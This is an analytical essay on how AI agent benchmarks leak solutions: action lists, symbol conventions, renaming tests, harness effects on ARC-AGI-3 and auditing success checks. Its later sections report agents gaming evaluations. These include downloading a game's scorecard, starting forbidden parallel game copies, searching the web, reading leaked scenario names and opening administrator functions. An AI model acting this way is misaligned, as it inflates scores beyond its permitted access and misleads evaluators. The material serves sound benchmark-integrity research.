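Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TALES* that benchmarks should not give agents the list of currently possible actions by default. Their benchmark combines ALFWorld, Jericho and three other sets of text games. They distinguish privileged information, which a player cannot get within the game, from domain information, which a player could discover by exploring or typing "help". The action list is privileged because the software around the game generates and checks it. In their view, giving agents such information inflates scores and hides differences between models.

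There is fairly good evidence that listing the possible actions inflates scores. In a set of cooking games, Qwen3-8B scored 18% with a minimal prompt and 39% with a prompt that included the list. With a prompt that gave only the general forms of the commands, which "help" would also reveal, it scored 32%. These prompts differ in other ways too, and one that added facts about the game to the command forms reached only 28%. Still, much of the gain from the list probably comes from knowing how to phrase commands rather than from leaked information about the game's state.

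Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with and without the list of possible actions. The list raised success substantially in ALFWorld and in one other set of games, made little difference in the cooking games, and lowered success in ScienceWorld, where the player carries out school science experiments. In ScienceWorld the list can become extremely long, and it includes harmless-looking actions that make the task impossible to finish. Such a list gives the answer away only when it is short or the right action stands out.

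On the two-key board, a list of possible actions could hide differences between models. Without the list, a model that understands the clue scores 100% and one that guesses scores 50%, but with it both can score 100%. Cui and colleagues compare prompts on only one model, so their results show inflated scores but can't show a narrower gap between models. Running several models with and without the list would test this directly.

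The strongest models no longer need the list in ALFWorld. Without it, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and several others solved all 12 ALFWorld games in *TALES*. The leak matters more for research on training small agents, where researchers often use ALFWorld scores obtained with the list as evidence that one method is better than another.

There is also a case for keeping the list, since many real programs show users which actions are possible. In WebShop, the simulated online store, the listed clicks largely repeat the buttons a human shopper would see on the page, so an agent that uses them is using the shop as its designers intended. Chen and Chen warn that others could use their tests to dismiss agents whose reliance on the list is harmless in real use.

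This defence works only if the agent will have the same list when it does its job. A shop can supply one, but a household robot cannot find out whether the egg will heat by trying to heat it and then restoring the kitchen to its earlier state. Cui and colleagues do not object to helpful software around a model either; they mainly want researchers to document it. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what a score obtained with the list measures.

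Designers can also change what the list contains. *AutoHarness* (2026) deletes the valid moves from its chess positions before testing. A chess move list reveals nothing hidden, since a player can work out every legal move from the board and the rules, but it saves the model that work. For games with hidden facts, a designer can state the command forms once at the start, which shows the agent how to write commands without revealing the current state. On the two-key board, the list could show "open door" whenever the agent is beside the door. Some models would then try the wrong key, and those failures would be evidence about whether they had understood the clue.

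## Reading the symbols instead of solving the task

Even without an action list, the board can reveal part of the solution. A familiar letter may give away a rule that the player was supposed to discover. A text board is also a table of characters, so a program can convert it to coordinates and search for the route. The model then doesn't need to reason spatially.

### Both shortcuts on one board

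In this version of the two-key board, the agent is `@`, the keys are `a` and `b`, and the door is `B`.

```
#######
#@..#G#
#a#b#.#
#.#.#.#
#...B.#
#######
```

The rules are the same as before, except that the prompt gives no clue which key fits, and trying a wrong key uses up one action instead of jamming the door. The designers want to know whether the model can find the right key by trial and error.

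A player that has to test the keys should start with `a`, because `b` is close to the door and quick to fetch if `a` fails. Here `b` fits, so this player needs 16 actions: six to fetch and test `a`, five to fetch and use `b`, and five to reach the goal. But many puzzles give a key and its door the same letter. A model that knows this convention takes `b` straight away and finishes in 11 actions, so it scores better without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

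The other shortcut starts with a few lines of Python:

```
rows = board.splitlines()
where = {ch: (r, c) for r, row in enumerate(rows)
                    for c, ch in enumerate(row)}
```

Now `where["b"]` is (2, 3) and `where["B"]` is (4, 4), counting rows and columns from zero. With a few more lines for the walls and the moves, a breadth-first search finds the shortest route. The search also depends on which key fits. The test `"b".upper() == "B"` determines that from the letters, so one program can use both shortcuts.

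### Changing the symbols

Researchers can check for the letter shortcut by changing the symbols and counting actions again. They can use neutral glyphs unrelated to the rules, or keep the letters but change the setup so the convention no longer holds. The table compares a player that matches letters with one that ignores them and tries the left-hand key first.

| Version | Keys and door | Key that fits | Matches letters | Tests the keys |
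|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar letters | `a`, `b` and `B` | Right-hand | 11 actions | 16 actions |
| Neutral glyphs | `?`, `&` and `%` | Right-hand | 16 actions | 16 actions |
| False convention | `a`, `b` and `B` | Left-hand | 20 actions | 11 actions |

With neutral glyphs there is nothing to match, so both players have to test. When the convention is false, the letter-matching player fetches `b`, fails to open the door and has to go back for `a`. Trying `b` first is still a sensible guess, but a model that keeps trying it after it has failed has a more serious problem.

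Researchers can also permute the symbols while keeping the rules, for example by drawing walls as dots and floor as `#` and updating the legend. A lower score then suggests that the model relied on the usual symbols. But a permutation can still let the model choose a key by matching its letter to the door's. If the two keys swap letters and the door becomes `A`, the right key still shares its letter with the door.

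A lower score after any of these changes could have other causes. The tokeniser may split an unusual character into several tokens or merge a row of them into one, which makes columns harder to follow. The model may also misread the new legend or reach its output limit while looking up symbols. Testing two sets of neutral glyphs, both with exactly one token per cell, would provide a control. If the model does well with one set and badly with the other, the characters themselves are lowering the score.

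An unchanged score is good evidence that the model doesn't need the familiar symbols, but it may still recognise the game from its structure.

### What renaming does to scores

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, turned symbol changes into a measure called the memory dependence score:

Δ = Γ − Γ_M

Γ is a model's accuracy with the original symbols, and Γ_M is its accuracy after remapping. In binary addition, for example, the remapping might replace 0 and 1 with A and B. A model that reasons only about the pattern should have a Δ near zero. Ma and colleagues report that language models depend on specific symbols, especially those that represent the values a rule operates on.

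Their tasks are symbol puzzles, not grid worlds. The remapping changes the problem and the answer but leaves the rule in its original notation, so a model has to translate between the two. A high Δ may therefore partly reflect poor translation instead of memorised answers.

Subtracting the two accuracies can also hide how much ability a model has lost. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks from eight domains, including Sokoban. The tasks were written in a formal planning language, not drawn as grids. In a second version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations.

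| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, random strings | Δ in percentage points | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 100% |

GPT-4.1's Δ is almost as low as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though GPT-4.1 could no longer solve any tasks. Its Δ is small because its accuracy was already low. Readers therefore need both accuracies to interpret Δ.

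Renaming did not fully disguise the games either. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Sokoban from its grid with pushable boxes, and also recognised three other domains. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to similar tasks may have helped there. But recognition gave no visible advantage, since the model solved seven fewer tasks after renaming in both the four domains it recognised and the four it didn't.

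Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Hitting this limit may explain some of its small loss.

### Symbols the model has to interpret

Designers can instead make interpreting the symbols part of the task. In some of Li and colleagues' arcade-style games, new symbols appear during play, and the model has to infer their meaning from the rules. For instance, when the player's character picks up a key, the character's object name changes from "nokey" to "withkey". A model that misses the change may keep looking for a key it already has.

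This is a weaker test of inference than it seems, because the prompt includes a table that links symbols to object names, and "withkey" is mostly self-explanatory. Win rates also depend on everything else a game requires besides reading symbols. In a game based on *Zelda*, Gemini 3 Flash won 76% of its runs, o3-mini 72% and GPT-4o-mini none, but these figures don't show which losses came from a misread symbol. Rerunning the same levels with neutral object names would measure inference directly.

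*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to neutral glyphs. Its Mystery Grid is a 10×10 board on which the letters A to E have hidden effects on the agent's score or energy. Some effects depend on the agent's position or remaining energy. The agent can move up to 30 steps, reset the board and try again, and at the end it must state what each letter does. Another language model grades that statement, so an agent cannot score well just by finding a good route by chance. Because the letters have an order, a model might still guess that A is better than E, but that guess would be of little use for effects that depend on position.

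### Right grids from unintended rules

A correct answer can also come from a rule the designers didn't intend. Beger and colleagues asked models to produce each ConceptARC grid and state the rule behind it, then classified the rules by hand. They called a rule "unintended" if it fitted all the examples but did not capture the concept, such as "top and bottom" or "inside and outside".

The table covers only tasks with a correct grid. The models worked at medium effort with Python available, and the people saw pictures.

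| Solver and input | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that does not fit the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| o3, image | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, image | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, image | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

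With text, more than a quarter of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 9% for people. The human figure excludes roughly a fifth of the rules because the researchers could not classify them. The percentages in the image rows for Gemini and Claude are rough because each row is based on only about 30 correct grids.

Some unintended rules relied on the notation, as the letter shortcut did. The text version writes each colour as a digit from 0 to 9, which is supposed to be an arbitrary label. In one task about "above and below", o3's rule was to find the "largest" colour and extend it upwards over the other colour. This worked because the relevant colour happened to have the higher number in every example. Different numbering would break the rule without changing the puzzle.

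People saw colours instead of digits, so they could not use this shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might do the same with text, but nobody has tested this.

A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The rules are still reasonable evidence, because they matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of the cases checked. However, when each model attempted 48 tasks three times, its rule received the same classification all three times for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. The percentages for unintended rules are therefore better read as overall frequencies than as evidence that a model has a fixed strategy for each task.

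With images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. These models often found the intended rule but misread or misdrew the grid. Accuracy therefore understated their abstraction ability with images, whereas it had overstated it with text.

### A colour code missing from the prompt

Beger and colleagues also tested directly whether the digits matter. They replaced the ten digits with punctuation marks in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two earlier sets of grid puzzles, and ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

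| Tasks | Digits | Punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The fall of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 is much larger than the difference between repeated runs. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on such tasks has overfitted the model to the digits. That is plausible, but tokenisation could produce a similar drop, because the tokeniser may group punctuation marks differently from digits. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would avoid most of this problem, because the characters would stay familiar. It would also prevent the model from benefiting from a memorised colour code or a numerical order that happens to help.

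The ARC Prize Foundation found evidence of such a memorised code in Gemini 3 Deep Think. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning while solving an earlier ARC puzzle. Both pairings match the benchmark's official code, but the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A random assignment of the ten colours has a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

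The foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. The excerpt supports this conclusion but doesn't show that the model had memorised any solutions. The colour code is public, but the official test tasks are private. The foundation worries more specifically that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the results. A model trained this way might handle a new private puzzle as a variation on a familiar one, with little new reasoning.

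For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". It also keeps the games' informal names private, because a name could give away the goal. Under these rules, the designers could not label the keys `a` and `b`, but they might still draw a key and its door in the same colour, and many players would match the colours before testing anything.

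A model can also recognise a game by its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban, and banning symbols doesn't prevent this. The foundation therefore requires each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical check, its designers ask whether one program that solves two of the games could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

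### The same board as text and as an image

When the board is shown as a picture, the model no longer gets a ready-made table of characters. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 225 Sokoban levels and 225 mazes, both as text and as pictures. The text version uses one visible character per cell, with an underscore for floor. The prompts differ only in the parts that describe and present the board. In the interactive setting discussed below, a model makes up to three moves and then sees the new board.

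| Model | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text | Maze, image | Maze, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8% | 32.4% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.4% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.4% | 0.4% | 32.0% | 14.2% |

Zhang and colleagues call the text score minus the image score the "visual cost". It is close to zero for the two leading models, but for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking it is 26.6 points in Sokoban and 37.7 in the mazes. When the same model had to give its whole Sokoban plan in one reply, the gap was only 7.6 points, because it solved only 8.9% of levels even with text. A small gap can therefore mean that the game is too hard for the model in either form. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct did better on mazes with images than with text.

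Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did worse with images than with text mostly because it misread the images, so the drop is weak evidence that it was exploiting the text. It gave the correct row and column of a marked cell 83.3% of the time with text and 23.3% with images. Printing row and column numbers along the edges of the picture raised its accuracy with images to 75.4% and its Sokoban success rate from 5.8% to 18.7%.

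Zhang and colleagues then trained the part of the model that processes images, using questions about the contents and positions of cells. They left the language model unchanged and gave it no practice at solving levels. The success rate in interactive Sokoban with images rose to 20.4%. The success rate for mazes solved in a single reply rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, although the training included no mazes. The model could already plan many of these routes, but it had been misreading the board.

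GPT-6.1's near-zero drop in performance doesn't prove visual reasoning either, because a model can copy the picture into text and work from the copy. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) examined the written reasoning of models solving pictures of mazes. The models typically transcribed the maze into a grid and then searched it cell by cell in words, and they continued to do so when the prompt told them not to build a grid or search a graph.

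This method requires the model to write a lot of text. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes with medium reasoning effort, using about 2,200 tokens per solved maze, but only 15 with reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of mazes from pictures and 90% when given the correct text grid, so transcription was its main obstacle.

Rodríguez Salgado treats this search as brute force rather than spatial planning. It differs from tracing a path by eye, but the model still has to keep track of walls, positions and dead ends itself instead of having a program do it. This takes more effort on larger boards. On ten 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 ran into its token limit and solved only four, while a breadth-first search in Python would finish almost instantly.

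### Does writing code count?

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes The Duck, the agent that won a June 2026 competition on *ARC-AGI-3* games. Tufa Labs built it around the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Its harness turns the game state into Python variables, and the model writes and runs code to examine the board and choose its actions. The model can also look at a picture of the board or the raw text grid. The second- and third-place entries showed pictures to another open model, Gemma-4-31B, which replied with an action in a structured format.

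This conversion is a shortcut if a benchmark claims to measure unaided spatial reasoning. The official *ARC-AGI-3* leaderboard gives models no tools or special harness, because the foundation wants to measure the model and not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. Results with special harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard. Even the official scores may include some help, since a company's model can use its own tools behind the interface, where the foundation cannot see them.

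If the benchmark tests problem solving by any available means, writing the program is part of the skill. The model has to decide which objects matter, describe how they behave and notice when the program's predictions are wrong. On the board with neutral glyphs, code can find the shortest route for either key, but the agent still has to try a key to learn which one fits. *ARC-AGI-3* hides its rules and goals, so converting its boards into variables reveals much less of the solution than it would in a maze whose rules are in the prompt.

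The competition result does not show how much the code helped. The winner ran a different model from the other two entries, and Tufa Labs attributes its gains to better base models and combining text with images. Tufa Labs also found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise.

Comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system that translates planning tasks into a formal language before solving them. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of four test sets and over 90% in the fourth, far better than it did alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it. Testing the two models only with the system would make them look about equally good and hide the large gap in their scores without it.

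The effect also depends on how the model receives the board. In Beger and colleagues' tests at medium effort, access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because the model could use image-processing libraries to recover a grid it otherwise read poorly. When o3 received the grid as text, its accuracy fell slightly with Python, from 77.1% to 75.6%.

Readers could judge either claim if papers reported scores with and without code, along with the programs the model wrote. The programs are worth reading even when the score is high, because one that contains `"b".upper() == "B"` shows that the model took the rule from the letters. In that case, the high score is weak evidence that the model would have tested the keys.

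## Solutions the agent can reach outside the game

An agent that can write and run code may be able to reach files, other software on the same machine, or the internet, depending on how the designers set up the harness. If the solution is in one of those places, the agent can score well without working it out.

### Ways around the game

On the two-key board with neutral glyphs, the agent has to try a key to learn whether it fits. It could avoid that test in several ways:

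- It finds an identifier, such as the name of the game or level. The name may describe the trick, or the agent may use it to look the game up.
- It finds a published solution, such as a recording that another player has posted or a file that the designers forgot to remove.
- It starts a second copy of the game and tries moves there that don't count.
- The harness already contains the answer, because its author studied the game and wrote the result into the prompt or the code.

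A player that already knows the answer finishes in 11 actions, but so does one that guesses correctly, so a single short run doesn't show that an agent knew the answer. If the designers pick the fitting key at random on each board, the best player without outside help averages 13.5 actions over many boards, because it needs 11 when the left-hand key fits and 16 when it doesn't. An agent that averages 11 over many boards must be getting the answer from outside the game.

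A second copy is especially useful in *ARC-AGI-3*, because moves made in the copy wouldn't count towards the agent's total. An agent may also write its own simulation of the game and experiment there, but this is not a leak, because the simulation contains only the rules that the agent has worked out.

### An audit of a coding agent

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding program. The agent writes a Python simulation of the game, checks it against everything it has observed, and uses it to plan before it makes real moves. To do this, the agent has to read files and run programs, so Rodionov also examined what else it could reach.

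The early harness already isolated the agent in a container, ran the game behind a separate server, and kept both the game's real name and "ARC" out of the prompt. But "ARC" still appeared in comments and settings that the agent could read, and the agent could recover the game's identifier from the server or from the list of running programs. It also had internet access with web search enabled. These gaps were worse in combination because the agent could use the identifier to search the web.

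Rodionov then reviewed the old runs. In one clear case, GPT-5.5 at medium effort appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game dc22. In an older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a parallel copy of its game, which the local version of the software allowed but the official competition does not. Several other runs tried to search the web but apparently found nothing useful. Simpler versions of the agent, which had fewer constraints, used these channels more often.

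Apart from the dc22 case, Rodionov found no strong evidence that the agent had gained much, but still discarded all the results from the old harness and closed the gaps. The new container does not mention ARC or the names of the games, it can connect only to OpenAI's services, and the server rejects a second copy of the game. Rodionov notes that these changes do not prove the setup is secure, because a capable agent might change its own settings.

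The local software also lets the agent replay levels it already knows, because sending a reset before the first move on a level restarts the whole game. This happened in one of the reported runs, and Rodionov ignored everything after the restart.

With the repaired harness, the agent averaged 58.12% using GPT-5.5 and completed 15 of the 25 public games. Using GPT-5.4, it averaged 41.29% and completed eight. These scores don't show how much the leaks had helped, because single runs vary too much to compare. On dc22, GPT-5.5 completed none of the six levels in 1,586 moves, while GPT-5.4 completed four with the same harness. Rodionov doesn't give the score of the earlier dc22 run, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't establish that the download had helped. On tn36, GPT-5.5 did much better than Rodionov's agents usually had when the leaks were open.

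Rodionov's repairs also can't remove what a model learned in training. Hiding a game's name makes it harder for a model to connect the game with something it has memorised, but the model may still recognise the board. The same problem affects *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (Kai, 2026). Kai, an AI assistant that writes on Daniel Miessler's website, ran agents in sandboxes that blocked everything except the model and the game, and they won 18 of the 25 public games. Kai concedes that only games newer than the model could rule out contamination from training.

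### A name that gave away the trap

The most detailed figures on a leaked name come from *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a drone-design game that tests whether agents can tell causes from correlations. The agent divides protection among seven parts of a drone, sends out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and sees damage only on those that return. It then submits a final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones.

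Each scenario contains a trap. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna attracts enemies, so most of the drones that return have broken antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes things worse.

When an agent asked which actions were available, the interface also returned the scenario's internal name. One name included the words "trap" and "env_shift". An agent worked out from the name alone that conditions would change between its experiments and the final test. Thirteen models repeated such names in their final reports, at rates from 20% of trials for Grok 4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1.

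An agent that repeats the name must have seen it, but the name may not have helped. The agent may only have copied it into its report as a heading. Other agents may use the name without mentioning it. The rate at which models repeat the name is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often they use it.

Chen and colleagues also reported that survival was 9 to 28 percentage points higher in the trials with a leaked name than in the repaired version, with an average difference of 18.5 points. For GLM-5.1, it was 94% instead of 66%. This is not strong evidence, because the two figures do not seem to cover the same scenarios. The 66% is almost exactly GLM-5.1's average over all 14 scenarios, which differ in difficulty, with average survival ranging from 25% to 78%.

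If tasks aren't matched for difficulty, a comparison can show a large gain from a leaked name that has no effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of 60 easy tasks and 30% of 40 hard ones, for an overall success rate of 66%. It repeats a leaked name in 50 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, perhaps because it writes fuller reports when things go well. Even if the name doesn't affect its play, its success rate on the tasks where it repeats the name will be 80%, 14 percentage points higher than its overall rate.

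An easy mix of scenarios probably doesn't explain GLM-5.1's whole gain, because the model never averaged more than 81% on any scenario after the repair. But its 94% is also above the 78% to 85% that Chen and colleagues calculate for the best possible designs. If those limits are right, leaked names can't fully explain the score either, because a name can only lead an agent to the best design. The limits may be too low, though, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on one scenario after the repair. The leaked names probably raised scores, but the 18.5-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how much.

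Looking for leaks can also keep an agent from finishing the game. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had access to a command line, it often explored the simulator's interface instead of experimenting with drones, and opened functions intended for administrators. It failed to finish 14 of 44 runs, mostly for this reason. Chen and colleagues left the unfinished runs out of its average survival rate.

### Winning without the leak

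Some scenarios can be won without a leak or an understanding of the trap. A script that gives every part maximum protection always won four of the six scenarios in one group. GPT-5.5, playing as an agent, won four of all 14 scenarios. The script averages only 52.7% survival over the whole benchmark, below the 75% that most scenarios require. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that undirected exploration can't win, but that average doesn't show the scenarios that the script always wins.

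In another scenario, the records that the agent receives at the start already contain a nearly optimal design. A script that submits this design unchanged always wins. In one session, MiMo-V2-Flash received these records but treated the weak antenna as the problem and strengthened it instead of submitting the recorded design. Its final design had a survival rate of 53.2%.

### From a leak to a higher score

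This kind of failure is common even when the solution is labeled. Engländer and colleagues planted a solution file in the agent's working folder for two sets of coding tasks. In AppWorld, where agents handle emails and calendars through simulated apps, the researchers added a command that was listed on the help page as returning the complete solution. They tested three models, with ten attempts per task.

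| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it | Runs in which GPT-OSS-120B used it | Change in GPT-OSS-120B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% | 37% | 44.5% to 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% | 17% | 45.9% to 46.9% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6% | 0.5% | 40.5% to 43.1% |

The solution was present in every run, but agents noticed it in only some runs and used it in fewer still. Even then, it didn't always turn a failure into a success. The effect on the score is

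Δ = u × g

where u is the share of runs that use the leak and g is the average change in the probability of success in those runs.

On Terminal-Bench, an 11.4-point gain from 37% of runs gives a g of about 0.31, but on SWE-Bench Verified g is only about 0.06. GPT-OSS-120B may have opened the file there mostly on tasks it would have solved anyway, or read the solution without following it.

The formula also shows that the leak can't explain all of GPT-OSS-120B's gain in AppWorld. The model used the solution in 0.5% of runs, which could have raised its score by at most half a percentage point. The other two points probably come from chance or from some side effect of changing the help page. A one-point difference on SWE-Bench Verified could easily be chance too.

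Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about unexpected information. But an agent that ignores a file called "solution" may also be doing what its developers want. Agents used the solutions more often when instructed to investigate every file, which is consistent with both explanations.

The low rates may not apply to current agents. Two of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7, are well behind today's best. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. The leak in the drone game was also harder to miss than a planted file, because the name appeared in a reply the agent needed anyway, while the agent must take an extra step to open a file.

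A researcher who finds an accidental leak can measure its effect by closing it and running the test again. The model, tasks, settings and number of attempts should stay the same, and the comparison should include every run, whether or not the agent noticed the leak. This avoids the problem with the drone scores, where runs that repeated the name may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also counts any time the agent wasted looking for the solution.

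The repair should change as little else as possible. Replacing a revealing name with a random code meets this standard, but cutting off the internet also removes documentation the agent could legitimately use. The test also needs many runs, because even with 100 independent runs in each condition and success rates near 50%, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

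### Knowledge built into the harness

A harness can supply the solution even if the agent never looks for one. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public *ARC-AGI-3* games by replaying human play. The foundation excludes these public games from its official leaderboard because developers can build knowledge of them into a harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes this from harnesses designed for the benchmark's games in general. For example, a prompt might advise the model to try every control once before planning. This doesn't reveal the solution to any particular game, but it does part of the exploration that the benchmark is meant to measure. The foundation tries to exclude this help too.

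As evidence, the foundation cites the hand-built Duke harness. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35. The foundation concludes that gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to new ones.

The example doesn't fit that conclusion well. The foundation had asked the researchers it hired to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and they had no access to the other games at the time. If the Duke harness came from this experiment, tr87 was as new to its designers as bp35, and the 97.1% shows that a harness can help on an unfamiliar game.

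Other results also suggest that the difference is partly due to the games. Rodionov's harness contains no instructions for particular games, yet both GPT models scored 100% on tr87 and under 5% on bp35. ARC Prize compares the Duke harness to The Duck, which won its June 2026 competition, where the games are private. The general approach can therefore work on games its designers have never seen, although its scores still partly reflect their work.

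### The harness builders' reply

A harness can also limit a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

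OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives the model information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products. By this account, the official harness was a confound that lowered the score, and removing that confound did not leak solutions.

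According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to compare models fairly. That is a good reason to use a common harness, but it can still suit some models better than others. A company could also defend almost any harness as the one its customers use, so readers need to know what each harness adds.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger gain, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in a general-purpose harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If the 99.95% comes from the public games, which outside developers can download, the comparison mixes the effect of the harness with the effect of easier games. The foundation's replay program shows that even a perfect score on the public games can be achieved without reasoning. A run on the private games would show how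 much of the gain remains.

### Current scores

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 results for both harnesses on private games.

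| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, but it matters a great deal with the Standard harness, where the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, where the harness can preserve it. ARC Prize doesn't report a test of this explanation.

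The harness also affects comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, released two months later, at 99.95%, without naming either harness. The first score comes from the old official harness that discarded reasoning, and the second matches GPT-6's best result with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. Using that score, the rise from GPT-5.6 is about 55 points instead of 92.

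In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize didn't name the harness for these scores either. GPT-6 Astra's best results with the two harnesses were 37 points apart, so the small gaps between these models don't show which would do best with the Standard harness.

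## Auditing a whole benchmark

Most of the checks in the earlier sections depend on one another, so a researcher who wants to run them all on one benchmark has to choose an order. This one works well:

1. Replay known solutions, and test whether the success check accepts good runs and rejects bad ones.
2. Run the reference players.
3. Sort the model's failed replies into classes.
4. Close or disguise each suspected leak and run the model again.

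The success check comes first because every later step uses its results. If the harness for the example board wrongly rejected the twelve-move route, some reference players would score too low, and anyone reading the model's failures would look for planning mistakes in runs that had reached the goal. Reference players come next because they take little compute to run, and because a board that no program can finish is not worth studying through a model's replies. Leaks come last because closing one changes the harness, and the effect is hard to interpret if the parser is still losing good moves.

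Fixing one problem can also cause another, so the earlier steps need repeating after each repair. For example, providing a list of possible actions removes illegal moves but can leak the solution, so the score may rise for either reason. Deleting the list stops the leak but brings back the illegal moves.

### Testing the success check

Four runs would make a good start on the example board. The ten-move and twelve-move solutions should pass. A run with no moves should fail, and so should a near miss in which the agent opens the door and stops in the doorway.

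*Anchor* (2026), a set of 300 tasks in business software, reports the two simplest tests. The stored solutions passed on every task, and a run that did nothing passed on none. Testing with near misses finds more faults. *Veritas* (2026) tried wrong answers on the official success checks of existing benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had checks that were too weak. For 24 of them, a run that did nothing passed the part of the check that compares databases. The other 33 checks rejected the empty run but accepted a near miss, so the do-nothing test alone would have left more than half of the weak checks undetected.

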